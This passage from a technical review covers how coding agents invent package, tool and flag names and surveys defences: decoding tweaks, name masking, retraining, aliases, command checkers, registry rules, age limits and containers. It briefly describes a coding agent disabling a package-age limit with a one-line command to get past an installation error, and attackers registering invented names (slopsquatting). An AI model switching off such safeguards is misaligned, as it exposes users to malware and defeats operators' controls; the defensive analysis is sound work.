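| Contrastive decoding | 29.8% | 74.8% |
| Active layer-contrastive decoding | 33.8% | 81.1% |
| DoLa | 38.0% | 84.9% |

Retrieval performed best on average on ordinary prompts and had the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations, but results varied widely between models. Self-refinement was the best method for Llama 3.1 8B in all four languages. DoLa did poorly on average mainly because two DeepSeek models invented between 54% and 91% of their packages when using it.

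Only retrieval and self-refinement helped much against fictional packages. The other five methods change how the model chooses among likely tokens, and a name that appears in the prompt is already likely. Retrieval was still unreliable, lowering the rate from 73% to 38% in Python but raising it from 57% to 63% in Rust.

A model could also lower its rate of invented names by recommending fewer or less useful packages. To check for this, Djire and colleagues measured how well each list matched packages with similar descriptions, and how well it matched the packages the model then used in its code. Greedy decoding scored highest on every version of this measure, so they consider it the best compromise. They did not test retrieval this way, so it remains an open question whether retrieval led models to recommend useful packages.

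The ranking applies to small models that list packages on request. When the models wrote complete programs, self-refinement increased the number of both invented and real packages. Some other methods damaged the code. With nudging, for example, 29% of the Rust programs by DeepSeek Coder 6.7B contained syntax errors.

Each method also used the same settings for every model, so better tuning could change the ranking. If an agent already has access to a registry, retrieval is the natural method to try first, but the developer should test it on that registry.

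### Masking names that do not exist

All seven of these methods leave the model free to write a nonexistent name. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, removed that possibility for packages. Their program checks the text against a list of real names while the model is writing it:

1. It watches the model's output until a `pip install` command appears in a block of code.
2. For each token that could come next, it checks whether any name on the list begins with the text that would result.
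3. If none does, it sets the token's probability to zero.
4. It lets the name end only where a complete name on the list ends.
5. It repeats this for every package in the command and then stops intervening.

Suppose a model is choosing a package to shrink a photo, and treat each name as a single token.

| Package | Probability before masking | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|
| `quick-photo-shrinker` (invented) | 0.5 | 0 |
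| `Pillow` | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| `opencv-python` | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so Pillow's becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. Either remaining package can resize a photo, so the mask has solved the problem.

The mask works less well when none of the likely names suits the task. A model that needs a package for reading an oscilloscope's files may end up with `pywfm`, an unrelated machine-learning tool. Without the mask, an invented name would have caused an installation error unless someone had registered it, but `pywfm` installs successfully, and the agent discovers the mistake later or not at all.

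Such substitutions are more likely because real names consist of several tokens. Liu and colleagues describe a model that recommended `google-protobuf` for Google's Protocol Buffers, a format for storing data, when the correct package is `protobuf`. The mask would permit `google-` because many real package names begin that way. It would then block the rest of the invented name, but the model could not go back and write `protobuf`, so it would have to finish with another package whose name starts with `google-`.

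Liu and colleagues tested the mask on five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each, another model wrote 1,000 coding tasks designed to provoke inventions. Without the mask, the models invented between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages. With retrieval and self-refinement combined, they still invented 1.3–6.2%, and with the mask they invented none.

That zero follows from the design, because the researchers used the same list of 706,618 PyPI packages both to restrict the models and to judge them. They did not measure how many of the recommended packages suited the task. The number of recommendations stayed similar for four of the models but rose by half for CodeLlama, from 1,004 to 1,514. Some of the extra packages may be substitutes that the model would not otherwise have chosen.

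The mask added only 0.06 to 0.58 seconds to answer times, an increase of 7–28%. Building the lookup structure from the full list takes about four seconds, but a developer only does this once per list. Scores on HumanEval, a standard coding test, did not change. Its tasks involve writing single functions and rarely require an install command, so this result mainly shows that the mask stays inactive in ordinary code.

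The larger limitation for an agent is that the tested version works only on `pip install` commands in a chat. It does not cover requirements files, setup scripts or import lines, and models write few install commands unless asked. Liu and colleagues say developers could extend the method to npm and other installers.

The list also has to be correct. An old list blocks new packages, and PyPI has grown by about 150,000 packages since Liu and colleagues made theirs. Even a current list may include malware that an attacker has registered under an invented name, which the mask would then allow. A reviewed list avoids both problems, but someone has to maintain it.

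The same technique works for structured tool calls. Some model providers offer a strict mode that turns each tool's schema into a mask. If `get_weather` accepts only `location`, the model can't add an invented `units` argument. But if the user wants Celsius and the tool returns Fahrenheit, the model has to detect the mismatch and convert the result.

Strict modes also allow invented values unless the schema lists the valid ones. With a schema that accepted any text, a mask would have let the factory agent search for `BOND-1`. If the schema had listed the valid stations, the agent could have written only a real station, but it could still have chosen the wrong one.

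Masking also does not stop a model from misusing a real tool. The models that Tzanis and Klontzas tested often used a tool even when it was meant for a different kind of data. A mask should therefore let the model decline to call a tool, for example by replying in ordinary text.

### Retraining the model

Training changes the model, so the improvement carries over to any program that uses the model, whereas a mask has to be applied every time the model runs.

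The simplest approach is to fine-tune the model on correct examples. In the 2024 package study, the researchers collected the models' own answers, removed those with invented packages and trained the models on the remaining 560,000.

| Model | Invented packages | Coding tasks solved on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 16.1% → 2.7% | 51.4% → 25.3% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.3% → 10.3% | 19.6% → 16.4% |

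After retraining, DeepSeek invented far fewer packages but lost half of its coding ability, which would be a very poor tradeoff for a coding agent. Liu and colleagues later found that the retrained models often failed to follow instructions about answer format.

Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, tried to avoid this damage with a more selective method called *adaptive unlearning*. The model writes code and lists the packages it needs, and a program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list. Training then treats three groups of tokens differently. It makes real package names more likely and invented ones less likely, and keeps everything else close to what the model already wrote:

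total loss = 1.00 × loss on real names + 1.25 × penalty for invented names + 1.00 × loss on all other tokens

An early version ignored the third group, and the model's coding ability deteriorated badly. The model rewords a prompt when it stops producing invented names, or after five rounds of training on it. This makes it harder for the model to learn only which names to avoid in one prompt.

| Model | Invented packages | Average score on four coding tests |
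|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 21.2% → 2.6% | 67.0% → 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite (16B) | 27.8% → 6.1% | 77.4% → 73.2% |

These results are much better than those from the earlier fine-tuning, but they show only that the improvement survives rewording, not that it extends to new tasks. The researchers trained the model on 20 prompts that had led to many invented names, then tested it on 40 prompts, two reworded versions of each original.

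The changes also extended further beyond package names than the paper suggests. The researchers measured how far the retrained 7B model's probabilities had moved from the original's, on a scale where 0 means no change. The shift was 0.08 for code, 0.99 for ordinary instructions and 1.42 for package recommendations. They did not test whether the retrained model followed ordinary instructions better or worse.

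Using the registry to judge package recommendations has its own weaknesses. In one example, training made a model less likely to recommend the invented packages `wsgi` and `asgi` for a web framework, and more likely to recommend `uvicorn` and `wsgiref`. `uvicorn` is a sensible choice, but `wsgiref` comes with Python, so nobody needs to install it.

A more serious danger is that an attacker could register an invented name before the researchers copy the package list. Training would then teach the model to recommend the attacker's package. Spracklen and colleagues point out that nothing in the process would reveal this, and recommend checking the list for such packages before training. Correcting the list later would fix a mask that uses it, but a model already retrained on the bad list would still tend to recommend the attacker's package.

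Flags have no central registry, so commands have to be checked in a different way. Li and colleagues used scores from KaliBench to reward a model during reinforcement learning. The model received partial credit for the right tool, flags and other arguments, a bonus if everything matched the reference command, and a further reward for following the output format. The researchers had already run the reference commands in an isolated system, so they did not have to run the model's attempts.

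Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning together raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score by 7.5 points, making it comparable to a 685-billion-parameter model. The score covers every part of a command, so the drop in invented flags may have been larger or smaller. Comparing commands with a single reference also penalizes different commands that do the same job.

The remaining approach, *preference training*, teaches the model to favour one answer from each of many pairs. Yin and colleagues tried it on the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had become much worse at declining after they trained it to reason and use tools. In some pairs, the necessary tool was missing and the preferred answer was to say so. They also included pairs in which the tool was available and the preferred answer was to use it, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

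| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After tool training with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| The same, told not to use unlisted tools | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| The same, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The written instruction made almost no difference. Preference training helped a great deal, but it erased almost half of what the model had gained from tool training. The final model was still better with tools than the original, but worse at declining. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing these failures unavoidably makes a model less useful, but they tested only one method on one small model, which cannot establish that. They did not try rewarding the model for declining during the original tool training, which might have worked better.

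### When the tools change

Most of these studies test a model on the kind of tools or prompts it trained on. Qi and colleagues examined what happens when the tools change. They tuned five existing methods for reducing bad tool calls on a standard list of tools, then tested each method on that list and on five altered versions. The altered versions had a replacement tool under another name, a reworded description, renamed arguments, all three changes at once, or extra tools with similar names.

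Three of the methods retrain the model. Relign trains it not to call a tool when none fits, PALADIN trains it to recover from failed calls, and Gorilla trains it to use retrieved documentation. LinSteer and PRISMS don't change the weights but adjust the model's activations as it runs. The table gives the error rates for Llama 3.1 8B with these methods and two others that the researchers tested separately. An error in the first two columns is a call to a wrong or nonexistent tool. The average covers all six lists and also counts bad arguments in the two lists where the argument names changed.

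| Method | Standard list | Replacement tool under another name | Average over all six lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 50.4% | 41.4% |
| Relign | 14.6% | 55.2% | 42.4% |
| PALADIN | 15.4% | 54.6% | 42.2% |
| Gorilla | 13.2% | 58.9% | 43.4% |
| LinSteer | 15.1% | 54.2% | 42.1% |
| PRISMS | 15.8% | 53.3% | 41.7% |
| RoTTuning | 14.5% | 35.3% | 35.8% |
| EscapeGuard | 7.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |

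All five original methods improved results on the standard list, and none lowered the average. The same was true for Qwen3.5 9B. The average rose only slightly, by 0.2 to 2.0 points across the two models, and the increases for PRISMS were not statistically significant. A developer who tested only the standard list would have reported a large improvement that disappeared when the tools changed.

This probably happened because the methods strengthened the models' existing expectations about tool names. After each method was applied, the models named their preferred tool more consistently when they could not see the list. Across the ten combinations of method and model, the average error rate rose most where this consistency had increased most. Ten cases is a small sample, but another experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers removed the part of LinSteer's adjustment that reinforced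 the model's expectations, the harm disappeared and most of the benefit on the standard list remained.

RoTTuning did better by training the model on tools with altered names and arguments, which lowered the average by more than five points in both models. However, it did worse than using no method when tool descriptions changed or similar tools appeared, neither of which its training had included. Developers who retrain a model for tool use should therefore vary everything about the tools that might later change.

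EscapeGuard is Qi and colleagues' own method. It uses the probes they trained to detect conflicts between a tool list and the model's expectations. When a probe's conflict score *P* exceeds 0.6, the method makes the model pay more attention to the names and descriptions of the available tools, and then to the schema of the tool it chooses. It does this by adding a bonus to the attention scores of those words:

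bonus = 1.8 × (*P* − 0.6) / 0.4

A conflict score of 0.8 gives a bonus of 0.9, which multiplies the weight of those words relative to the rest of the prompt by about 2.5. If the score is 0.6 or lower, the model runs as usual.

EscapeGuard lowered the average error rate from 41.4% to 17.2% for Llama and from 38.7% to 15.6% for Qwen. It also lowered the rate by 10 to 12 points for two newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and added only 4–6% to the running time. Another test used pairs of similar requests that needed different tools. When the five earlier methods fixed an error on one request, they caused a new error on the other request in 37–50% of cases, compared with about 4% for EscapeGuard.

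The method barely reduced wrong argument values, and Llama still made errors on 24.3% of requests when the list contained tools with similar names. It needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial model do not have. So far only its inventors have tested it, mostly on the same kinds of changes used to train the probes, so an independent test with real software updates would be valuable.

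### Changing the interface to fit the model

Someone who controls the tool but not the model can make the tool's names more predictable. This worked well when Lee and colleagues tested it by renaming tools after the models' own answers.

Renaming a tool breaks any program that uses the old name, so an alias is often better. Some tools already have aliases for human users, such as `grep`, which accepts both `--color` and `--colour`. A developer could collect the names that several models produce when they aren't shown the schema, then add the most common ones as aliases.

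An alias must also do what the model expects. If the weather tool accepts `units` but ignores it, the mistake produces no error. If the developer makes `units` convert the temperature, the model's guess becomes correct. This can mean building a new feature because models invented it. The sheet-music website Soundslice did so in 2025, after ChatGPT told people the site could import guitar music written as plain text. Its founder, Adrian Holovaty, was glad to help those users but questioned whether companies should develop features in response to misinformation.

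A tool can also reject the wrong name and suggest the right one. Recent versions of Python do this for misspellings, so if an agent writes `photo.resise(...)`, the error message suggests `resize`. But Python compares spellings, so it would not suggest `resize` for the invented `shrink_to`. Many invented names are plausible words rather than misspellings, and for those the tool needs to list the valid names or suggest one with a similar meaning.

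The main objection to aliases is that they reward guessing. An agent whose guesses work has little reason to read the help text, and training it on such tools could strengthen the habit, so that it guesses just as readily with tools that have no aliases. Accepting a guess can also be dangerous. A script that accepts `--overwrite` as short for `--overwrite-all` may replace every file when the agent meant to replace one.

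A suggestion avoids most of this danger because nothing happens until the agent tries again. The version-control program Git lists similar commands by default when a user mistypes one, but it can be set to run the closest match automatically. Aliases make sense for harmless actions with only one likely meaning, such as looking up the weather. For anything that deletes, overwrites or sends data, a suggestion is better because avoiding a wrong guess is worth the extra step.

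Nobody seems to have measured how many aliases a typical tool would need. Different models often invent different names, so covering every guess would be impractical. For packages, however, a small set of names shared by all the models in Churilov's study accounted for much of the total. If tools and flags follow the same pattern, a few aliases for the most widely shared names could prevent a large share of the errors.

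## Checking names before the action runs

Even a retrained model with well-named tools will sometimes invent a name, so an operator can have the harness check each action before running it. It makes sense to start with quick, certain checks.

| Check | Example of what it catches | What the harness should do |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | `get_weather` with `city` instead of `location` | Block the call |
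| Syntax | `ls "holiday photos`, with no closing quote | Block the command |
| Program | `shrinkphoto beach.jpg`, when no such program exists | Block the command |
| Flags | `ls --sort-by-date` | Warn the agent |
| Package rules | `pip install quick-photo-shrinker` | Block it or ask a person |
| Isolation | A malicious package that looks for passwords | Limit the damage |

Schema validation applies to structured tool calls. The harness compares the call with the tool's schema and reports any mismatch to the model without contacting the server. But almost any shell command satisfies the schema of a typical coding agent's command tool, so the next three checks must inspect the command itself.

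### A checker for shell commands

Althoubi's checker, which collects flags from help texts, performs all three:

1. It passes the command to `bash -n`, which parses a command without running it.
2. It uses `which` to look for the program on the machine.
3. It compares each flag with its list for that tool, and keeps separate lists for subcommands such as `git commit`. If it has no flags for a tool, it lets the command through.

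Althoubi tested the checker on 9,930 commands for 482 tools. The 1,986 valid commands came from tldr, a collection of human-written examples. He made the 7,944 invalid ones by altering commands, with equal numbers of nonexistent programs, syntax errors, invalid long flags and invalid short flags.

| Version of the checker | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Program only | 25.5% | 0% |
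| Syntax and program | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, program and flags | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but checking only long flags | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| The same as the full version, but abstaining on ambiguous flags | 95.8% | 7.0% |

The check takes a median of 2.55 milliseconds per command. The first command for each tool can take a few seconds, because the checker has to read the help text.

The catch rates are less informative than they look. The checker and the tests for invalid commands both use `bash -n`, `which` and flags extracted from the same kinds of help text, although Althoubi describes the tests as independent of the checker. The checker was therefore bound to catch every syntax error and missing program. It caught 91.6% of the invalid flags, close to the 91.1% of tools for which it had a list of flags. The false alarm rates are better evidence, because people wrote the valid commands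 for their own purposes.

The ambiguous flags are those with one dash and several letters. Letting them through caused no missed errors in the test only because none of the invented flags had that form. KaliBench showed that models do write such flags, and the abstaining version would miss a mistake such as `sort -reverse`.

### Why the flag check should only warn

Althoubi recommends blocking a command if it fails the syntax or program check, but only warning the agent about a suspicious flag. The first two checks query the shell directly, so a failure nearly always indicates a real error. The flag check relies on an incomplete list, so a valid flag may fail because the help text omits it.

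Even the exact checks can wrongly reject a command. `bash -n` rejects an unfinished fragment of a longer command, and `which` does not find aliases or functions the agent has defined in its current session. Althoubi advises letting such commands through.

The case for warning rather than blocking is stronger when most commands are valid. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 commands, of which 50 are invalid. The full check flags about 48 of the invalid commands, but also 95 (10%) of the 950 valid ones, so only about a third of its 143 alarms are correct. If the harness blocked every flagged command, it would stop about two valid commands for each invalid one.

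The share of correct alarms depends on how often the agent makes mistakes:

correct alarms = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of commands that are invalid, *c* is the share of invalid commands the checker catches, and *f* is the share of valid commands it flags.

| Invalid commands | Correct alarms, full check | Correct alarms, abstaining on ambiguous flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 12% |
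| 5% | 34% | 42% |
| 15% | 63% | 71% |
| 80%, as in the test | 97% | 98% |

The 15% row is close to the rate of syntax errors that Nakamura and Eguchi found in commands for network devices. A strong agent using familiar tools may make far fewer mistakes, in which case most alarms would be false.

A false warning does little harm, since the agent can check the help text and run the command anyway. Even when the warning is correct, it may not help much, because `ls` would reject `--sort-by-date` itself. The check is more useful when one line contains several commands. In `mv beach.jpg originals/ && ls --sort-by-date originals`, the photo has already moved by the time `ls` reports the error.

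### Why it is not enough for a name to exist

These checks establish that a name is real, but it can still refer to the wrong thing. In a second test, Althoubi applied 640 edits to Python files. When an edit identified a function only by its name, it changed the wrong function 12.7% of the time, because the file contained two functions with that name. Edits that quoted the exact code they were replacing never changed the wrong place, as long as the program refused ambiguous matches.

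A package can also exist and still be the wrong one. If an agent needs to extract tables from a PDF and runs `pip install tabula`, the installation succeeds. However, *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) points out that `tabula` is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. The right package is `tabula-py`. Similarly, `haystack` is a tool for searching a program's memory, while the framework for building AI applications is `haystack-ai`.

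An attacker's package passes an existence check for the same reason, so the check protects an agent only until somebody registers malware under the invented name.

A registry lookup can also reject legitimate names. Schipper looked up the 34 packages that his coding agents had tried to install in August 2026. The only one missing from the registries was an unpublished tool he had written himself. An early version of his script also mistook the ordinary words `installation`, `both` and `binaries` for package names, and all three turned out to be registered packages. This is one developer's experience, but it shows that finding a name in a registry is weak evidence that the name is correct.

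### Comparing the rules for packages

An operator can add several stronger rules, which work best in combination.

| Rule | What it stops | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Every package that nobody has reviewed | A bad new version of an approved package | Someone has to review requests |
| Lockfile | Unexpected changes to packages already in use | A bad package that the agent has just added | Developers have to update it deliberately |
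| Minimum age | Malware that someone reports during the wait | Malware that nobody reports in time | New features and security fixes arrive late |
| Reputation score | New packages with little information | An attacker who fills in the missing details | False alarms about young, honest projects |
| Human approval | Packages that the reviewer finds suspicious | Packages that the reviewer approves out of habit | The reviewer's time |

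An approved list offers the best protection against invented names, because it blocks them even if an attacker has registered them. It would also stop `tabula`, unless the reviewer made the same mistake as the model. The list may not need to be long. Schipper's agents tried only 34 different packages in a month, though a large company would need many more.

A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the package. According to *package manager trends* (2026), pnpm, an alternative to npm, will no longer install a package whose hash does not match. This check protects later installations but not the first one. If an agent adds an attacker's package, the lockfile will record it, and everyone else on the project will install the same malware.

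For unattended jobs, the operator can forbid changes to the lockfile, for example with the command `pnpm ci`, introduced in version 11. An agent that only runs tests can then use every package the project needs but cannot add an invented one.

### How much a waiting period helps

A minimum age makes the installer ignore versions published too recently. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports a review by William Woodruff of ten attacks on software packages. In eight, the malicious version was a danger for less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have blocked most of the attacks. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, found that a one-day wait would have stopped every attack on its own list. Several of those packages carried valid proof of where they came from, so checking their origin would not have helped.

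These results may not carry over to slopsquatting. When an attacker takes over a popular package, thousands of people install the bad version and somebody soon notices. A package under an invented name may get only a few downloads a week, so it could go unnoticed long after the wait is over. Checking a package's age also doesn't catch an innocent but unrelated package such as `tabula`.

The drawback is easier to measure. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy server that blocks npm and PyPI releases until they are seven days old. The proxy refused 71 downloads in its first 12 days, about six a day. The ones Jurković examined were all normal releases of well-known packages.

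Waiting is more dangerous when the new version fixes a security flaw, so some tools allow such updates to skip the wait. Dependabot, GitHub's service for updating packages, does this automatically. Bundler, which installs Ruby packages, lets the user set the wait to zero for one command.

Where the operator sets the age limit also matters, because an agent may be able to switch it off. JFrog's *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours* gives a one-line command for doing this in Yarn, another JavaScript installer, and a coding agent trying to get past an installation error could run it. To avoid a limit set on a company-wide proxy, the agent would need access to the proxy's settings or a way around the proxy.

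### Scoring unfamiliar packages

A reputation score is meant to distinguish an attacker's package from a legitimate one, using information such as the package's age, author and links. Two detectors from 2026 show how difficult it is to test whether such a score works.

Raj and Sahu built their checker for models that people run on their own computers. The first layer checks whether a package name exists on PyPI. If it does, a second layer scores the package on ten features, eight based on its name and two on its PyPI record. The scoring program is a random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees.

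They tested the system on 300 Python requests that they wrote themselves, including 105 designed to make the model invent names. Llama 3.1 8B had two attempts at each request. If both failed, the system passed the request to the larger Llama 3.3 70B.

| Stage | Requests | Ended with no flagged packages |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 300 | 186 |
| Second attempt | 114 | 28 |
| Larger model | 85 | 14 |

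In total, 228 requests (76%) ended with no flagged packages. One request never reached the larger model because of a usage limit. The larger model often repeated the smaller one's invented package names, such as `vectorcache` and `fastyaml`. Raj and Sahu suggest using a second model from another family, but did not test this.

Some of the flagged names were probably correct, so the 76% doesn't measure the detector's accuracy. The detector flagged existing packages 90 times, and 54 of those flags were for `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`, which are all correct import names for real libraries. For example, the `tabula-py` package is imported with `import tabula`. Since the detector reads import lines as well as install commands, many of these flags may have been false alarms.

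This is a side effect of a security measure. The detector uses a table to translate import names into package names, but only when PyPI has no package under the import name. If it always used the table, an attacker who registered `cv2` could benefit from the good reputation of `opencv-python`. The detector could avoid both problems by recording whether each name came from an import line or an install command.

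Raj and Sahu also tested the second layer separately on packages it had not seen in training. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bad packages caught with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.83 to 1.00 across combinations of training and test data from seven models. But each test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names, so a single mistake could change the score a lot.

A much simpler rule, which flagged a package only if it lacked both a listed maintainer and a GitHub link, had an average F1 score of 0.99, compared with 0.98 for the random forest. A stricter version, which flagged a package if either was missing, scored only 0.55 because it also flagged real packages that lacked only one. An attacker could easily fool the first rule by adding a GitHub link. The PyPI data also rarely shows a project's maintainers, so small legitimate packages without a GitHub link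 can look suspicious.

Hillah and colleagues' detector gives a probability instead of a yes or no. A name missing from PyPI gets about 98%, and a package registered within the past 180 days with no listed author gets 30%. The operator can then set separate thresholds for review and blocking. For example, they could have a person review anything above 20% and block anything above 90%.

The 30% is the researchers' judgement, but the detector can revise it as people review packages:

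new probability = (3 + *s*) / (10 + *s* + *f*)

where *s* is the number of confirmed bad packages and *f* is the number of false alarms. After 20 false alarms and no confirmed cases, the probability falls to 3/30, or 10%, and such packages no longer reach the review threshold.

The researchers tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of Python code from six models. Of these, 1,134 came from realistic tasks and the other 600 from requests for obscure or invented libraries.

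| Version of the detector | Alarms that were right | Invented names caught | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry check only | 95.6% | 88.1% | 0.016 |
| With package information | 91.5% | 88.1% | 0.029 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of alarms that were right. Both values are low, but they depend heavily on the obscure requests. The realistic tasks produced no invented packages, so any alarm there would have been false, whatever probability the detector gave. The shell checker's alarms likewise become less reliable as mistakes become rarer.

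Adding the package information produced ten more alarms, all about two recently registered packages that the users had requested by name. The test counted all ten as false because the packages exist. The researchers do not claim that either package is malicious, so nobody knows whether these alarms were useful. The packages were 65 and 156 days old, so a seven-day waiting period would not have blocked either one.

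The catch rate has a similar limitation, because the test also used a registry lookup to determine which names were invented. A plain lookup would therefore have scored 100% on this test, even though it would miss every package an attacker had registered.

### What the tools do by default

Package managers tightened their defaults considerably in 2026, mainly in response to attacks on existing packages.

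| Tool | Minimum age by default | Scripts that run during installation |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | None, but available as an option | Skipped unless the project approves them |
| pnpm 11 and later | One day, with an important exception | Blocked unless the project approves them |
| Recent versions of Yarn | Three days | Blocked |

The University of Cambridge's *use package managers securely* describes the Yarn defaults. Python's installers, pip and uv, offer a minimum age as an option. uv can also check packages for known malware, but the user has to turn this on. Dependabot now waits three days by default, but only for updates it proposes itself, so the delay doesn't affect an agent that runs `npm install`.

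According to pnpm's *Dependency Resolution Settings*, if no version of a package is old enough to meet the one-day limit, pnpm installs one that is too new by default. This exception is mainly useful for legitimate new packages, but pnpm would also install a package that an attacker registered under an invented name an hour ago, because it has no older version either.

An operator can close this gap by setting the age limit explicitly, even to the same 24 hours, because pnpm then enforces it strictly. According to the release notes for *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, strict mode asks for approval in an interactive terminal and otherwise stops the installation. An unattended agent usually has no such terminal, so its installation would fail.

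Blocking installation scripts removes one common way for malware to start. Version 12 of npm, released in July 2026, skips unapproved scripts, prints a warning and installs the rest of the package (Gooding, 2026, *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*). Skipping scripts can break legitimate packages that need to compile code, and sometimes the failure appears only when the program later tries to use them.

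It also doesn't stop malware in the package's ordinary code, which runs when a program imports the package. An agent often imports a package moments after installing it, so the protection may last for only one step. npm 12 also blocks dependencies from arbitrary web addresses by default. This would probably have hindered PhantomRaven, which relied on such downloads.

Coding agents inherit these defaults when they use the same installers. Their own permission systems have a different purpose. Claude Code's automated classifier, for example, is designed to detect dangerous actions, and an install command can look ordinary. Human review helps only if the person reads the request, and Claude Code's users approve nearly every request they see. An operator who wants human review should therefore reserve it for packages new to the project, so that people see few enough requests to examine each one.

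### Isolating what gets through

Some bad packages will pass every rule, so the agent should install and test new ones in a container, an isolated environment with its own files. The container should hold a copy of the project but none of the user's passwords or access keys, and it should connect only to the registry and any other services the task requires. Malware in the container would then have little to steal and few places to send stolen data. Keeping the agent there after installation also limits the damage from malware that runs only when a program imports the package.

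Setting up an isolated container takes work, and some tasks need real credentials. The container protects the user only while the package stays inside it. If a developer accepts the agent's changes and runs the project on an ordinary computer, any malware in the package runs there too. Someone should review any new packages before the changes leave the container.

Restoring an earlier copy of the files is a weaker substitute for checking names before the action runs. Althoubi notes that an automatic restore system acts only after it detects an error, so it misses silent failures. Restoring files also cannot take back a password that malware has already sent to an attacker.

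A container also helps with harmless mistakes, because the agent can test a package before relying on it. If it installs `tabula` and calls `tabula.read_pdf` on a sample file, the call will fail, because `tabula` is an old text formatter that cannot read PDFs. The agent can then discard the container and install `tabula-py` in a new one.
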